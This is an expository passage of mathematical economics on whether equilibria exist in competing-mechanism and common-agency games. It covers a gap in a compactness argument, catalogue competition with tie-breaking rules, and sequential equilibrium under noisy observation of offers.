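To test the assumption, suppose two principals each choose $-1$ or $1$, one agent has a type uniform on $[0,1]$, and no agent cares what the principals do. No agent gains by lying, so every measurable mechanism is incentive compatible, including the oscillating strategies $s_n$ treated as functions of the agent's report. Any two of these are $2^{1-1/p}$ apart in the $L^p$ norm, so no subsequence converges and the set of incentive compatible mechanisms is not compact.

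The weak topology restores compactness if the agents' types satisfy absolute continuity, but expected payoffs can then be discontinuous because all the principals respond to the same reports. For example, if two principals each earn $a_1a_2$, they are like the players who saw the same number. Each earns 1 whenever both use $s_n$, but 0 in the limit.

So the printed proof has a gap, but the game still has an equilibrium, in which both principals always choose 1. More generally, whenever the agents are indifferent and the principals' payoffs are continuous in actions, we can treat the reports as public information and measurably select an equilibrium between the principals for each $t$. This approach doesn't work for agents who care about the outcome, because incentive compatibility then links what a principal does after one report to what it does after another.

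The example therefore shows that a step of the proof is wrong, but the conclusion may still be true in general. The repository record for *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* lists no revision after August 2023 and no journal version, so no later version appears to have corrected the proof.

### Cases in which an equilibrium exists

With finitely many types, a mechanism is a finite list of lotteries, one for each type profile. If action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions, the set of mechanisms is compact and $V_k$ is jointly continuous in the principals' mechanisms, so Han's argument applies without changes.

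An equilibrium also exists if each principal's payoff depends only on the agents' types and its own action. $V_k$ then depends only on $\pi_k$, and it has a maximum because it is weakly continuous on a weakly compact set. Each principal can offer a mechanism that attains this maximum, whatever the others do.

If agents' payoffs are not separable, a principal has to consider its rivals' offers even when it does not care about their actions. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies this problem with one agent. It replaces the agent's payoff from each of a principal's outcomes with the best payoff the agent could get by combining that outcome with the rivals' offers. For example, suppose a buyer who wants one bicycle values it at $v$, and seller 2 charges $r$. Seller 1 then faces a standard single-seller problem with a buyer who will pay up to $\min\{v,r\}$. Feng shows that the sellers'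 separate solutions form an equilibrium if the buyer can break ties in a way that suits them all.

Incentive compatibility can itself prevent fast switching. Suppose two retailers buy from one supplier, whose unit cost $c$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. After a report of $c$, retailer $k$ buys $x_k(c)$ units for a payment $y_k(c)$, both between 0 and 1. The supplier earns $y_k(c) - c\,x_k(c)$ from that retailer. A supplier with cost $c$ must not gain by reporting $c'$, nor the reverse, and adding these two conditions gives

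$$(c'-c)\,\big(x_k(c)-x_k(c')\big) \ge 0.$$

Purchases therefore never rise with the reported cost. By Helly's theorem, any sequence of such purchasing rules has a subsequence that converges at almost every cost. Incentive compatibility determines the payments from the purchases up to a constant, so the payments converge along a further subsequence. If the retailers resell at a price of $4 - x_1 - x_2$, each retailer's profit is continuous in the two mechanisms jointly and concave in its own, so an equilibrium exists even though both retailers respond to the same report. With several suppliers, a retailer's average purchase over the other suppliers' reports has to fall with a supplier's cost, but the purchases themselves can still oscillate.

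### How far the others can punish a principal

Han also defines the lowest payoff to which the other principals can hold principal $j$ when it replies as well as it can:

$$\underline{V}_j = \min_{\pi_{-j}}\, \max_{\pi_j}\, V_j(\pi_j,\pi_{-j}).$$

A principal who earned less than this in equilibrium would deviate. Han uses compactness and Berge's maximum theorem to show that the minimum and maximum exist, so the same gap appears here.

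A different argument works for two principals. With one mechanism fixed, $V_j$ is weakly continuous in the other, so principal $j$ has a best reply to each rival mechanism. The payoff from that best reply is the maximum of continuous functions of the rival's mechanism, so it is lower semicontinuous and attains its minimum on a compact set.

With three principals, this argument fails because the two that punish the third respond to the same reports. Suppose principal 3 earns $1-a_1a_2$. It earns 0 whenever principals 1 and 2 both use $s_n$, but 1 when they use the limiting coin tosses. Principals 1 and 2 can still hold principal 3 to 0 here by always choosing 1, but an exact minimum is not guaranteed in general.

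We can instead define $\underline{V}_j$ as the greatest lower bound on what principal $j$ can earn. The other principals can then push $j$'s payoff as close to $\underline{V}_j$ as they like, which is enough to deter $j from deviating from any outcome that gives it strictly more than $\underline{V}_j$.

### Catalogues offered to a single buyer

Most existence results developed for competing principals concern common agency, in which the principals share a single agent who has private information. With one agent, a mechanism's effect depends only on which contracts the agent can obtain by sending some message, so each principal can instead offer a menu of those contracts.

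*Three Principles of Competitive Nonlinear Pricing* (Page and Monteiro, 2001) studies firms that use such menus, called catalogues, to compete for a buyer who deals with at most one firm. One example shows why direct mechanisms are not enough. It has two contracts, $A$ and $B$, and three equally likely types of buyer. Firm 1 earns 6 from selling $A$ and 3 from selling $B$, while firm 2 earns 3 from $A$ and 6 from $B$. The table gives expected profits for the most relevant catalogues, with firm 1's profit first.

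| | Firm 2 offers $B$ | Firm 2 offers $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 offers $A$ | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Firm 1 offers $A$ and $B$ | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both firms offer both contracts, although no buyer ever chooses $B$ from firm 1. Firm 1 offers it to deter firm 2 from dropping $A$. If firm 2 did so, the third type of buyer would switch to firm 1's $B$. If firm 1 left $B$ out, firm 2 could drop $A$ and raise its profit from 3 to 4. A direct mechanism lists only the contracts that some type chooses, so it cannot include this threat.

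To prove existence, Page and Monteiro assume that the set of possible contracts is a compact metric space, that the buyer's payoff is continuous in the contract, and that profits are upper semicontinuous with an integrable bound. A catalogue is any nonempty closed set of contracts. Two catalogues are close if every contract in each is close to some contract in the other. The set of catalogues is compact under this distance. No firm's strategy is a function of types, so strategies like $s_n$ cannot arise. However, the set of catalogues has no convex structure, so the firms must be able to randomise over catalogues.

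Profits still jump when the buyer is indifferent between firms, so Page and Monteiro use Reny's theorem for discontinuous games. They show that the game is payoff secure when the buyer's payoff is the value of the product minus its price, the values are equicontinuous across types, and costs are bounded and lower semicontinuous. Under these conditions, a firm can make the same small cut to all its prices and outweigh any small improvement in its rivals' offers for every type of buyer at once.

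Their original model breaks each tie in favour of whichever firm's profit is being computed. Fajardo and Carmona (2006), in *Existence of Equilibrium in The Common Agency Model with Adverse Selection*, object that in general no behaviour by the buyer justifies every firm's expectation that ties will be broken in its favour.

A market with one product shows how much this matters. The buyer values the product at 1. Firm 1 can make it at no cost, and firm 2 can make it for 0.3. If both charge 0.5 and each expects to make the sale, firm 1 expects a profit of 0.5 and firm 2 a profit of 0.2. Neither wants to change its price, since raising it would lose the sale and lowering it would reduce profit. Any common price from 0.3 to 1 is an equilibrium in this sense. But the buyer buys only once, so at least one firm would actually gain by charging slightly less than 0.5.

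*Catalog competition and Nash equilibrium in nonlinear pricing games* (2008) replaces this convention with a rule that gives a tied sale to the firm that would profit most from it. Under this rule, both firms can charge 0.3 in equilibrium, with firm 1 making the sale. The proof uses a result for games with compact strategy sets from Monteiro and Page's *Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in compact games* (2007). That result requires a form of payoff security. It also requires reciprocal upper semicontinuity, meaning that a jump can lower one player's payoff only if it raises another's.

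Breaking ties with a coin toss can violate this requirement. If firm 1 charges just under 0.2 and firm 2 charges 0.2, firm 1 earns almost 0.2 and firm 2 earns nothing. If both charge 0.2 and a coin toss breaks the tie, firm 1 earns 0.1 and firm 2 loses 0.05 on average, so both are worse off.

In this market an equilibrium exists even when a coin toss breaks ties. Firm 1 can charge 0.3 while firm 2 draws its price uniformly from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes a tie almost impossible and gives firm 1 no incentive to raise its price. But the 2008 paper gives an example in which the catalogue game has no equilibrium under random tie-breaking.

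### Letting the agent break the ties

In *Existence of equilibrium in common agency games with adverse selection*, Carmona and Fajardo (2009) look for the buyer's strategy and the principals' offers together, instead of fixing in advance how the buyer chooses among equally good contracts. In a menu game, that choice determines how payoffs are divided at a discontinuity. They build on a 1990 theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame, in which this division is part of the solution.

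The 2006 presentation lists assumptions under which an equilibrium exists in which the principals may randomise over menus. Each principal's set of contracts is compact, and the agent's type belongs to a complete separable metric space. Payoffs are measurable in the type and continuous in the contracts, and the principals' payoffs are bounded. The lotteries available to the agent form a nonempty compact convex set that varies continuously with the menus. The agent's strategy is a measurable function of the type and all the menus, and it must be optimal for every type after every profile of menus.

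The theorem covers agents who can sign with only one principal, agents who can sign with all of them, and mixtures of the two. A principal's profit may also depend on its rivals' contracts, as in the game where Han's argument failed.

This is because the agent can coordinate the principals' actions. In that game, each principal can offer the menu $\{-1,1\}$, and the indifferent agent can toss one coin to choose either $1$ from both menus or $-1$ from both. This is a legitimate strategy for the agent, and it gives the principals a payoff of 1. Two direct mechanisms that toss separate coins cannot reproduce this coordination.

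### Choosing an equilibrium after every offer

With several agents, each profile of offers $g$ leads to a message game that may have many equilibria, and the principals' payoffs depend on which one the agents play. If principals randomise over offers, we can average those payoffs only if the selected equilibrium varies measurably with $g$.

If message sets are finite, a mechanism is a finite list of lotteries, so each principal's set of mechanisms is compact when the action sets are compact. If payoffs are also bounded and continuous in actions, and the agents' types satisfy absolute continuity, then expected payoffs are jointly continuous in the offers and the agents' strategies. A limit of continuation equilibria is therefore a continuation equilibrium after the limiting offers. The selection theorem used earlier for public information then gives a measurable choice of continuation equilibrium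 as a function of the offers.

But a measurable choice can still leave a principal with no best offer. Suppose a retailer earns 1 if a supplier delivers, and offers to pay $x$ on delivery, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Delivery costs the supplier nothing, so it delivers whenever $x$ is positive and is indifferent when $x = 0$. If we choose refusal at 0, the retailer has no best offer, because it could always gain by replacing a positive payment with a smaller one. If we choose delivery at 0, the retailer's best offer is 0.

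Simon and Zame's theorem gives a suitable selection, but it requires the set of possible payoffs after each $g$ to be convex. A single agent can make the set convex by randomising between optimal choices, but several agents usually cannot, because if each randomises independently between two equilibria, the result need not be an equilibrium. They can do so if they all see a public random number after the offers and use it to decide which equilibrium to play. Under the conditions above, the whole game then has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which principals may randomise over mechanisms.

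Without the public number, an equilibrium is less certain to exist. Greinecker and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Harris, Reny and Robson showing that games with finitely many stages and observed actions may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, even when payoffs and action sets are well behaved.

A principal's private information creates a further problem. Greinecker and colleagues illustrate it with an example essentially due to van Damme and Manelli. Ann's type $t$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. She chooses $a$ in $[-1,1]$, and Bob sees $a$ and chooses $b$ from $\{-1,1\}$. Ann receives $-|t-b+a|$ and Bob receives $ab$, so Bob matches the sign of $a$ when $a \neq 0$ and is indifferent when $a = 0$.

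If $t = 1$, Ann wants the smallest positive $a$, and if $t=-1$, the negative $a$ closest to 0. Both types could settle on $a=0$ only if Bob chose their favourite action there, but their favourites differ and Bob cannot tell them apart. So no equilibrium exists in which Bob replies optimally to every $a$. An equilibrium does exist if Ann can also announce her type. She can choose 0 and announce $t$ truthfully, and Bob, who is indifferent, can choose her favourite action.

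### Offers from a continuum that everyone sees

Greinecker and colleagues prove that a sequential equilibrium exists in a large class of games with several stages and a continuum of actions. Roughly, a sequential equilibrium requires sensible behaviour even after moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. The theorem's assumption on information excludes the standard mechanism game, so it can't be used to treat that game's two stages together.

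Let $h$ be the history of moves and signals before stage $\tau$. The player who moves at that stage sees a new signal $s$, and the probability that $s$ lies in a set $E$ must have the form

$$\int_E g_\tau(h,s)\, \mu_\tau(ds).$$

The density $g_\tau$ must be continuous in past actions and bounded by an integrable function of $s$, and the distribution $\mu_\tau$ must be the same for all histories. These conditions extend absolutely continuous information to games with several stages. If an agent sees an offered price exactly, $\mu_\tau$ must give that price positive probability. Only countably many prices can have positive probability, so the theorem does not apply when agents see exactly which offers were chosen from a continuum.

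The theorem can apply if each agent sees the offers with a private error that has a continuous density, such as a normal density. A uniform error fails because its density jumps at the ends of its range. The agents also cannot share one noisy report of the offers, because their signals would then be identical.

As in the Milgrom–Weber proof, the proof moves these densities into the payoffs, so the signals become independent of earlier moves. Expected payoffs are then continuous and linear in each player's strategy, suitably represented. To get sensible behaviour off the equilibrium path, the proof forces players to experiment with small probabilities, finds an equilibrium, and takes a limit as those probabilities go to zero.

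A firm that moves first can keep most of its advantage even if its rival observes its move with a little noise. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 4 minus total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces $4/3$ and earns about 1.78. If firm 2 sees firm 1's output exactly, firm 1 produces 2, firm 2 produces 1, and firm 1 earns 2. Now suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's output with a bounded error that satisfies the density condition. Greinecker and colleagues show that when the error is small enough, firm 1 earns close to 2 or more in every sequential equilibrium.

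But the firms must randomise, because a 1999 result of Maggi implies that firm 1 produces only $4/3$ in any pure equilibrium of such a game, no matter how small the error is.

A 2020 theorem by Roger Myerson and Philip Reny allows players to observe actions chosen from a continuum, though it restricts chance moves more tightly. They consider strategies that are nearly optimal and eventually give every action positive probability, and take limits of the resulting outcomes. But as Greinecker and colleagues explain, these limits are finitely additive distributions, and there may be no strategies that produce them. In the example with Ann and Bob, Ann can reveal her type through the sign of an ever smaller $a$. In the limit she chooses 0 and Bob still matches her type, although he can no longer infer it from her action.
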